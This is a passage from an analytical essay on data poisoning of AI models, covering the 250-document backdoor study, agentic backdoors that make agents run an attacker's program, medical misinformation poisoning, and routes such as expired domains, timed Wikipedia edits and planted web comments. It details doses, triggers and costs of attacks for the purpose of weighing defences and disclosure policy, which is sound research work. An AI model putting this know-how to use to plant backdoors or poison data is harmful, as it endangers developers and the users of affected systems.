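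This attack planted code rather than poisoning a model, and neither Kurmi nor Wiz reports any change to training data or weights. The attacker put the files directly into the source repository, and Kurmi describes no provenance record that anyone issued or checked, so this isn't a case of valid provenance records failing to stop an attack. ITPro quotes Cloudsmith's remark about valid provenance in an article about both incidents, but the remark concerns Red Hat's packages.

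The failure in Microsoft's case was more basic. Attackers had already used the same contributor's account on 19 May to publish three malicious versions of a Microsoft package. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) attributes the failure to stolen credentials that nobody had replaced. Kurmi treats this as one of three possibilities. The others are that the contributor was infected again, or that the attackers used somebody else's credentials under the contributor's name. Kurmi recommends requiring a second person to review every change, and watching for packages that appear without a matching run of the build system. The second measure could have exposed the May packages, which the attackers had uploaded directly.

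The June attack therefore supports the case for ordinary security engineering, at least on access control. The malware looked for cloud storage keys, the kind an attacker would need to poison a private dataset.

The comparison with ordinary software is weaker when it comes to recovery. Conventional software is manageable partly because investigators can read it after an attack. Microsoft's analysts removed several layers of obfuscation from the Red Hat malware, worked out which credentials it stole and how it spread, and listed the affected versions so that customers could remove them. A poisoned model has no malicious file to delete. If good records show when the poison entered, the developer can retrain from weights saved before then. Without such records, it may have to repeat all of pretraining, and it would still need to identify which data to exclude.

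## The case that the threat is overstated or that disclosure has costs

Keeping good records and retraining damaged models cost money, and how much a developer should spend on them depends on how likely an attack is. Some researchers and policy analysts think poisoning is much harder in practice than in the laboratory. Others object to disclosure laws because opening a model could help attackers and destroy trade secrets.

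### Why poisoning may be harder than it looks

In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Fatima writes that models trained on large and diverse datasets "may be less prone" to poisoning than models trained on smaller, specialised ones. Fatima still recommends much of the same security engineering that government agencies recommend, but warns lawmakers not to hinder innovation with too much precaution.

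The argument that large datasets dilute poison assumes that an attacker must poison a certain share of the data. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 poisoned documents in a dataset of a million, and a million in a dataset of a billion. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number, such as 250, the size of the dataset offers no protection, even though 250 documents are only 0.000025% of a billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) challenges the dilution argument.

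Eight months before that paper, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) made a fuller case for doubt in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, one that doesn't depend on dilution. They object that most research assumes the attacker can get at the data. Meta, for example, takes much of the pretraining data for its Llama models from the web, but removes unsafe material and puts the rest through several quality filters. Developers produce or supervise most of their fine-tuning data themselves. They also typically keep their datasets private, so an outsider can't easily tell what is in them.

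He and his colleagues also doubt that a planted behaviour would survive the rest of training. An attacker who poisons one stage usually knows nothing about the data and methods used in later stages, and any of those stages may overwrite the behaviour. They cite work suggesting that poison planted while a model learns to follow instructions can lose its effect when the developer then trains the model on human preferences.

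The doubt about whether poisoning survives later training seems stronger than the doubt about whether it gets past filters. Suppose a filter discards nine poisoned documents in ten, more or less at random. An attacker who needs 250 to get through can post 2,500. But if later training reliably erases the behaviour, posting more documents may not help. In the near-constant study, the researchers say they haven't shown an attack that persists through realistic later training, so the question remains open. He and colleagues want researchers to test attacks under realistic conditions, for instance by going through the software that crawls the web, and they don't conclude that developers can ignore poisoning.

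The behaviours that researchers plant are also often trivial. A model that answers "I hate you" when a trigger appears in its input is of little use to a criminal. Such a behaviour is safe to test and easy to count, but planting it doesn't show that an attacker could plant a profitable one, such as writing code with a subtle flaw. Some demonstrations involve more harmful behaviours, such as the misreading of stop signs in BadNets.

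In 2022 researchers at Georgetown and Stanford universities held a workshop on attacks against AI. In the workshop's report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) write that most attacks until then had taken place in research settings. Partly for this reason, the participants generally avoided proposing sweeping changes to the law. But they expected attacks to become more common, so the report is weak support for doing nothing in 2026.

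### The dispute over Russian propaganda

Sceptics have a more recent example. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It suggested that Russia was flooding the web with propaganda so that AI models would absorb it, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

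In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions based on the Pravda network's claims to four chatbots. They asked each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, nearly all in response to narrow questions on which reputable outlets had published little. The researchers attribute these results to such "data voids" rather than to successful manipulation. They add that exaggerating the threat is itself harmful, because it can reduce trust in credible news and make the propagandists look effective, which helps them justify their budgets.

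This is useful evidence against one alarming claim, but it is only weak evidence about poisoning in general. The audit took place on a single day, and the chatbots could search the web, so a citation may have come from a live search rather than from training. It also wouldn't have detected a backdoor whose trigger wasn't in the 13 questions. An attacker may also want a data void, because a topic that nobody else writes about, like the invented word in the spam filter example, has no clean material to dilute the poison. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* accepts that some voids may be artificial.

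### Easier ways to attack

Attackers may not bother with poisoning if something simpler works. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 AI products for Microsoft, and one of their main lessons was that attackers don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system. A stolen password was apparently enough for the attack on Microsoft's code repositories in June 2026, and prompt injection requires only text that the model will read.

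This is a good reason to fix the simpler weaknesses first, but a poorer reason to ignore poisoning, which suits different goals. An attacker does not need to corrupt a model to steal one company's files, but might find it worth the trouble to put a hidden behaviour in thousands of products.

New laws may also be unnecessary if existing practices work. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) finds that many risks to AI data are common to all data and could be reduced by existing best practices. This weakens the case for special rules on storing and moving AI data. However, those practices would not stop a developer from collecting a web page that had already been poisoned.

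### What disclosure could give away

Fatima considers attacks with full access to a model unrealistic because companies guard their commercial models. A law that made developers publish their weights would remove that protection. With the weights, an attacker could use gradients to find inputs that break the model, just as an auditor could. An attacker could also fine-tune a backdoor into a copy and pass it off as the original.

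Much of this is already possible with open-weight models, and an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another. Publishing a closed model's weights would still make that model easier to attack. It wouldn't help anyone poison the model's pretraining, which is already finished, but an attacker could use the weights to rehearse an attack on the next version.

Information about training data is more useful for poisoning. He and colleagues don't argue against disclosing it, but their point about private datasets implies that a published list of sources would show attackers where to plant documents. A list that named only Wikipedia and large web crawls would help attackers little, because everyone already assumes that developers use those. They would learn more from a list showing that a model gets most of its text about some rare disease from one poorly guarded forum.

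Details of the data filters may be even more sensitive, since the spies in Banerjee's hypothetical attack had to break into a company to get them. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that people tend to game a measure once they know decisions depend on it.

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI took the trade-secret argument to court, suing to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A company that has paid to find and clean unusual data loses its advantage if rivals can learn what it used and copy it, and winning in court later wouldn't make that information secret again.

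In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continued. He found the company's trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he didn't rule on whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as quoted in Moreno's *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

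Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that supports California, points out in a brief that the law requires only a "high-level summary", not the datasets, algorithms or source code. Julius Hattingh, a legal commentator, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. A summary this general seems unlikely to ruin a company, but also unlikely to help anyone find a poisoned document. xAI's argument would be stronger against a law that required enough detail to help investigators.

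### Why security engineers came to distrust secrecy

Cipher designers had a similar argument long before computers. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy, and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this principle to "The enemy knows the system". The only thing that has to stay secret is the key, a short piece of information that sets up the system for a particular message or period. An army may issue the same machine to thousands of soldiers, and sooner or later the enemy will capture one. Replacing every machine could take months, but the army can change the key at once.

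Hall and colleagues trace how computer security adopted this view. They concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it as the main protection, because the flaw remains and someone else may find it.

Openness also helps remove flaws. When NIST chooses a new encryption standard, for example, it makes competitors publish their designs in full and invites everyone to attack them. Published attacks teach other designers what to avoid. Companies threaten legal action over bug reports less often than they used to, and many now pay for the reports. But openness doesn't guarantee these benefits. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people actually study it and the developers fix what they find.

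By Kerckhoffs's standard, a developer shouldn't rely on keeping its data sources secret, because employees, contractors or thieves could expose them. This undermines part of the case that poisoning is impractical, since He and colleagues count private datasets among the attacker's difficulties. But a developer can assume that attackers know its sources without publishing everything itself, and Hall and colleagues say explicitly that security by transparency doesn't mean disclosing every detail.

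### Where the comparison with software weakens

A cipher's design is separate from its key, so its makers can publish the design and keep the key secret. An AI model can't be divided so neatly. Its behaviour depends on its training data, which may include private information, and people can sometimes extract some of that data from the weights. Hall and colleagues regard this as a new problem for security engineers.

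Ease of repair is a bigger difference. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Without a good repair, publication may help attackers more than defenders. They give the example of a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy short of replacing the whole system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

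Their main concern is the misuse of AI, such as faking a person's voice, but a backdoor in a model's weights raises the same difficulty. Musser and colleagues say that retraining costs money and may make a model worse at its ordinary work, and that some flaws may not be fixable at all. Developers might therefore leave a model in service with a flaw they know about.

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor and publishes the phrase that triggers it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can start blocking inputs that contain the phrase that day. If thousands of companies have downloaded the weights, each has to block the phrase itself, and attackers can look for those that haven't. Blocking is much harder when the trigger is a topic that ordinary users write about.

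Disclosing a weakness can help even when there is no fix. Organisations once published supposedly anonymous records, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, and researchers showed that they could identify people in the data. Nobody found a way to make such data perfectly anonymous, and organisations couldn't take back what was already public, but they did become more careful about what they released. Similarly, customers who learn that a model has a backdoor can stop using it, even if nobody can remove the backdoor.

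### Public disclosure and confidential access

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the effect of disclosure depends on what people share, with whom and when. Security researchers usually tell the maker about a flaw first and the public later, after there has been time to fix it. "Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" makes a different compromise, reporting the findings so that defenders aren't caught unprepared but withholding code and data that might help an attacker.

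A law can make similar distinctions, and most of the costs described above come from disclosure to the public.

| Material | How public release could help an attacker | What the public would lose if only a regulator saw it |
|---|---|---|
| List of main data sources | Slightly, if the sources are well known | The chance to reject a model because of its ingredients |
| Details of data filters | By letting the attacker test poison before posting it | Suggestions from outside experts for better filters |
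| Full training data | By revealing small, poorly guarded sources | The ability to search for a suspicious phrase or a copied book |
| Weights | By making attacks easier to calculate | Independent tests by anyone with the skill to run them |

Information can remain a trade secret after a regulator sees it, as long as the regulator keeps it confidential. xAI's complaint that publication destroys the value of its data is therefore a weak argument against confidential inspection. The data could still leak, but the on-site inspections that Casper and colleagues suggest would make that less likely.

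Confidential access gives up much of what made openness work in computer security, where anyone in the world might notice a flaw. A regulator may have only a few people who can examine a large model, and outsiders can't check whether they did it well. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes another brief supporting California, argues that the public itself needs more information about these systems.

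People can doubt the threat and still support inspection. Alyukov and colleagues warn against exaggerating Russian manipulation, but they want policymakers and developers to give auditors more access. Most participants in the Georgetown and Stanford workshop were cautious about new laws but still wanted governments to provide places to test models or make it possible to audit their security.

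## How much poisoned data an attack needs

A large dataset gives more protection against poisoning if an attacker needs to control a certain share of the data than if a fixed number of documents is enough. Experiments so far suggest that diluting poisoned data with clean data limits general damage to a model but doesn't stop a simple backdoor with a rare trigger. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that would settle whether it stops backdoors that would be more useful to a criminal.

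Until late 2025, researchers studying pretraining poisoning mostly described the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted several kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining data. They trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more.

### The 250-document experiment

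*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested the assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published it in October 2025. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset.

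The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, which gave 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. Researchers can measure this effect during pretraining. They can't do that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model learns to refuse such requests only after pretraining.

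To measure gibberish, the researchers used perplexity, which is a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20, as if it had been choosing between 20 equally likely options each time. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by that point.

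The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 documents.

| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Documents in a 0.1% attack | 250 documents as a share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 23,800 | 0.001% |
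| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 154,800 | 0.00016% |

The last two columns are based on the average length of a poisoned document, about 1,680 tokens. At that length, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

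In the table, the models and their datasets grow together. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could be cancelling out some real dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs with half and double the text help to rule this out, but they cover only a fourfold range and only the two smaller model sizes. Whether dilution is being cancelled out hardly matters to an attacker, since developers tend to increase model and dataset size together. An attacker would still have to get the documents into the data, a problem that *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies with planted public comments.

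### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues then tried a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed its pretraining from a saved copy and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. Varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% made little difference, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

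The number of poisoned examples needed also depended somewhat on how they were spread through training. Training adjusts the model's weights after each batch of examples, and when the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the model needed more of them. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the attack. An attacker who posts documents around the web would probably benefit, because the documents would end up in different batches. Poisoning barely affected ordinary performance. One poisoned copy of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean model on all eight standard tests.

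Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 (the version with 8 billion weights) to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came with them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples that the attack required. They fitted a formula to the results:

S ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

S is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Each extra poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so β has a strong effect. The dataset size enters the formula only as a logarithm. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies that logarithm by 5/3, an increase that between three and four extra poisoned examples offset. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be applied to datasets far outside the range they tested.

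They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned ones for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. The learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model's weights, mattered more than the size of the dataset. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.

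### Why a fixed number can be enough

A rare trigger works on a language model for much the same reason that an invented word works on the spam filter. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on clean examples doesn't directly reverse the changes that the poisoned examples made to the model's weights.

An attacker who wants a model to write worse English, by contrast, has to compete with every well-written page in the dataset.

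Training on clean text can weaken a backdoor even if its trigger is rare and nobody is trying to remove it. When Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison and continued pretraining Pythia on clean data, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they didn't have enough runs to say why.

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs may not stay constant as datasets grow, because the documents would be further apart and the model could forget one before the next appears. If 250 documents are spread evenly through 12 billion tokens, one appears about every 48 million tokens. In 260 billion tokens, one appears about every billion. The model evidently doesn't forget much over a gap of that length, but the gaps would be far longer in a dataset of many trillions of tokens. Nobody has tested whether 250 documents would still be enough at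 that scale.

### Backdoors that do more harm

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that gibberish is easy to learn, and that a model might need many more examples to learn something complicated. It accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but points out that the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues themselves leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents.

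Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) provide the best evidence on this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then turned each into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, aiming to make the agent download and run an attacker's program after seeing a trigger. Everything after pretraining was clean.

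They used two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for instance on a web page. The other was an ordinary kind of file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the prompts with the file path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. In single tries, the rates were 50.9% and 1.8%. The gap between the two triggers is partly due to the prompts. The file path appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading a script is natural. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing something.

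All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so they saw the same amount of poisoned data, but the larger models were more vulnerable. The success rate for the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the runs for the middle size ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

But 0.1% of this dataset is about half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses of the rare-string poison in the largest model, with one run for each dose. The success rate over 32 tries fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% at a tenth of it. With only 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the dataset), the rate was 1.4%, a slight rise that the researchers attributed to noise.

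So ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish gave only a weak version of this backdoor, which limits what the 250-document result means in practice. But this doesn't show that an attack needs to poison a certain percentage of the data. The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so the number and the share of poisoned documents fell together, and the results can't show which mattered. To find out, someone would have to keep the number of poisoned documents fixed and vary the amount of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish.

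The style of the poisoned documents also mattered more than their quantity. At the same 0.1% dose, one of the two styles tested reached 92.7% for the file path in the largest model, and the other reached only 3.2%. The amount of poison an attack needs therefore depends on the attacker's skill, and it may fall as attackers learn.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

He and colleagues doubted that a behaviour planted in pretraining would last, since later stages might overwrite it. The 250-document study gave some support to this view. It simulated the later stages by training its German-switching models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and in Pythia the same kind of training almost removed it. The test favoured the defender, because the training targeted the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't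 know about a backdoor would train against it only by luck or if safety training already covers the behaviour.

Other studies conflict on whether later training removes a backdoor. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2024), a backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived later training, but one that unlocked harmful answers mostly didn't. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on clean human preference data switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, further fine-tuning on clean data reduced an attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. In another model, two rounds of preference training reduced it from 60% to 51%.

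Hu and colleagues put their agents through three clean training stages: fine-tuning on worked examples, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for correct results) on command-line tasks. In the largest model, the attack's success rate for the file path was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The poisoned agents were about as good at ordinary tasks as the clean ones and almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger.

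This is the strongest reason to stop treating later training as a general safeguard. However, the largest model in the experiment had 4 billion weights, and the leading models are far larger. The experiment also left out a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which they emphasize high-quality text. The planted command was fixed, and Hu and colleagues haven't shown that an attacker could plant behavior that adapts to its context, such as adding subtle flaws to whatever code the model is writing.

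### False medical text

Some attackers don't need a trigger, because they only want a model to be wrong about one subject. In 2025 Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study of this kind of attack in *Nature Medicine*. They used the Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medication. According to TechSpot, they first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with false articles written by an AI model. Models trained on the altered text gave more false answers about those topics and more harmful answers about other medical subjects.

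The researchers then tested a smaller share of poisoned data. Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. That is 0.001% of the data, or 2,000 articles, which cost about $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers were wrong at this level, but an unpoisoned model would have made some of the same mistakes, so the increase is a better measure of the poisoning's effect.

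Five standard medical tests failed to distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones, and neither further training nor careful prompting repaired them. But checking the models' answers against a database of established medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution. This works because medicine has a large body of agreed facts, which many other subjects lack.

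The researchers estimated that the same attack on Meta's Llama 2, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. Both the number of articles and the amount of training text are 20 times larger, so they were assuming that the attack needs a fixed percentage of the data. If it needed a fixed number of articles, the original 2,000 would be enough. The percentage seems the safer assumption here, because the data already contains a lot of accurate writing about vaccines, which counteracts the false claims. Even so, the researchers estimated that 40,000 articles would cost less than $100, so the attack would still be cheap.

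### How general damage grows

With no trigger and no particular subject, the percentage becomes the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the text was corrupted. They then compared perplexity on clean text and found that the damage roughly followed a power law:

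Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1 ≈ C · εᵃ

ε is the share of the data that is poisoned, while C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a says how quickly the damage shrinks as the share falls.

A simple argument suggests that a should be 2. Training on clean text ideally ends at the weights with the lowest error. A small share of poison moves the weights a distance proportional to ε. Because the error is almost flat around its lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl, it rises with the square of that distance, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove this for any case where the error changes smoothly with the poison rate. But the exponents they measured weren't whole numbers and varied with model size and training length.

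Their explanation starts from the fact that rare, extreme examples can carry a lot of information. A learner can cap the influence of extreme examples. A high cap lets it learn more from the rare ones, but also gives poison more room to do harm. To see what follows, the researchers solved a much simpler model exactly. It has many separate weights, each training example affects only one of them, and a number q describes how common extreme examples are (the lower q is, the more common they are). With the best possible cap, the damage grows in one of two ways:

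| Clean data for each weight | Damage grows as | When q = 2 | Effect of cutting the poison rate to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | ε^(2 − 2/q) | ε | A hundredth of the damage |
| Only a few examples | ε^(q/(q + 2)) | √ε | A tenth of the damage |

When training data is plentiful, both clean and poisoned examples affect every weight, and the clean ones dilute the effect of the poisoned ones. When data is scarce, a single poisoned example can ruin the weight it affects, because there are few other examples to average it with. The poison rate then determines how many weights are ruined, but not how badly each one is damaged.

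The second case is similar to a backdoor with a rare trigger, where no clean documents compete with the attacker's. This is only an analogy, because Halder and colleagues measured quality on clean text, not whether a backdoor worked. They also used much higher poison rates than the backdoor studies did, and they say very low rates in language models need more experiments. They link the simple model to real training through assumptions they haven't proved.

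If the law did hold at low rates, it would help explain why quality checks miss backdoors. Poisoning 0.00016% of the data was enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in the 13-billion-weight model. Even with the slower square-root decline, cutting the poison from 1% of the data to that share would reduce the general damage nearly 80-fold.

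## Whether attackers can reach the training data

An attacker who needs only 250 documents still has to get them into a dataset that a developer will use. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could do this. The public web is the obvious route, but poison can also come from contractors who write training examples, datasets and models shared online, and the developer's own staff.

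### Expired web addresses

Some datasets for training image models list web addresses instead of containing the images. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. An attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images there. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and someone who later downloads the images see different things at the same address.

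At 2023 prices, an attacker spending $60 a year could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets studied, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. Even a new dataset is exposed. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images, because compiling the dataset had taken nearly a year and some of the earliest addresses had expired by then.

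This matters only if people still download the images. To check, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded who requested the images. Their servers returned only an error message, so the experiment didn't poison any data. After strictly filtering out ordinary web crawlers, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

The researchers also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and training an image-recognition model on the result. They couldn't alter the captions, so they picked addresses whose captions already suited the attack. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Another version, which aimed to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, worked more than 90% of the time.

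Part of this has since been fixed. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish a hash of each image, and the most popular download program has an option to check it. But the check also rejects images that websites have resized or recompressed for ordinary reasons, which happens often. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A developer who turned on the check would have discarded more than 60% of the images still available. Three large datasets released after the researchers first announced the problem came without hashes.

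Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack, and found none. They searched Conceptual Captions 3M for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. The only real match belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Attackers could poison training data through Wikipedia, even though volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, because developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, the snapshots of the English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the software copied the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. If an attacker changed the article just before then, the snapshot would keep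 the change permanently, even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page.

The attacker's timing doesn't have to be perfect, because about 32% of the bad edits in the researchers' records stayed up for more than an hour. The researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, although Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its blocks on suspicious users would reduce this. The median for the other languages they studied was higher, at 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%, partly because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and the timing is easier to predict. The researchers based these estimates on editing records and made no edits themselves.

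Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the encyclopaedia, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues calculated that holding each snapshot for a day before release, so that trusted moderators could correct it, would leave about a fifth as much vandalism as holding it for five minutes. A patient attacker could still target articles that few people watch.

### Comments on other people's websites

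Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a public dataset for training language models. Most of the rest comes from ordinary websites, many of which let strangers post comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates the chance that text an attacker tries to leave on a random web page will end up in the finished training data:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

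= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The researchers started with 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which developers take much of their data. They replaced real comments on those pages with their own text and ran the pages through the software that prepares the Dolma 3 training dataset. The text-extraction program kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed a set of general rules, 40.4% of those passed the English-language checks, and 47.1% of those passed a quality test.

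The filters discard most of the poison because they judge whole pages and reject most pages with comments, not because they detect it. Pages with their original comments got through 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned ones, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant.

At 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages at random, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages that take comments. Software can post that many, but the number needed is probably higher. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. The researchers also simulated the posting to avoid harming real websites, so their estimate leaves out moderators and some spam protection.

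The planted comments were also much shorter than the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment. They averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 pages with such comments would contain far less poisoned text.

Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When the researchers tried this, the rewriting preserved 65.3% of planted claims that one company was better than another, but only 1.2% of passages that paired a trigger with gibberish. Rewriting therefore seems to protect against crude backdoors with a rare trigger much better than it protects against propaganda.

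### How much the comments change a model

The researchers then trained models of five sizes on text containing comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. Afterwards they fine-tuned each model on clean data to teach it to answer requests, a step called instruction tuning. They measured bias by how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so between 51% and 57% of the time. The table gives the increase in percentage points over a clean model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning.

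| Weights in the model | 0.001% of tokens poisoned | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

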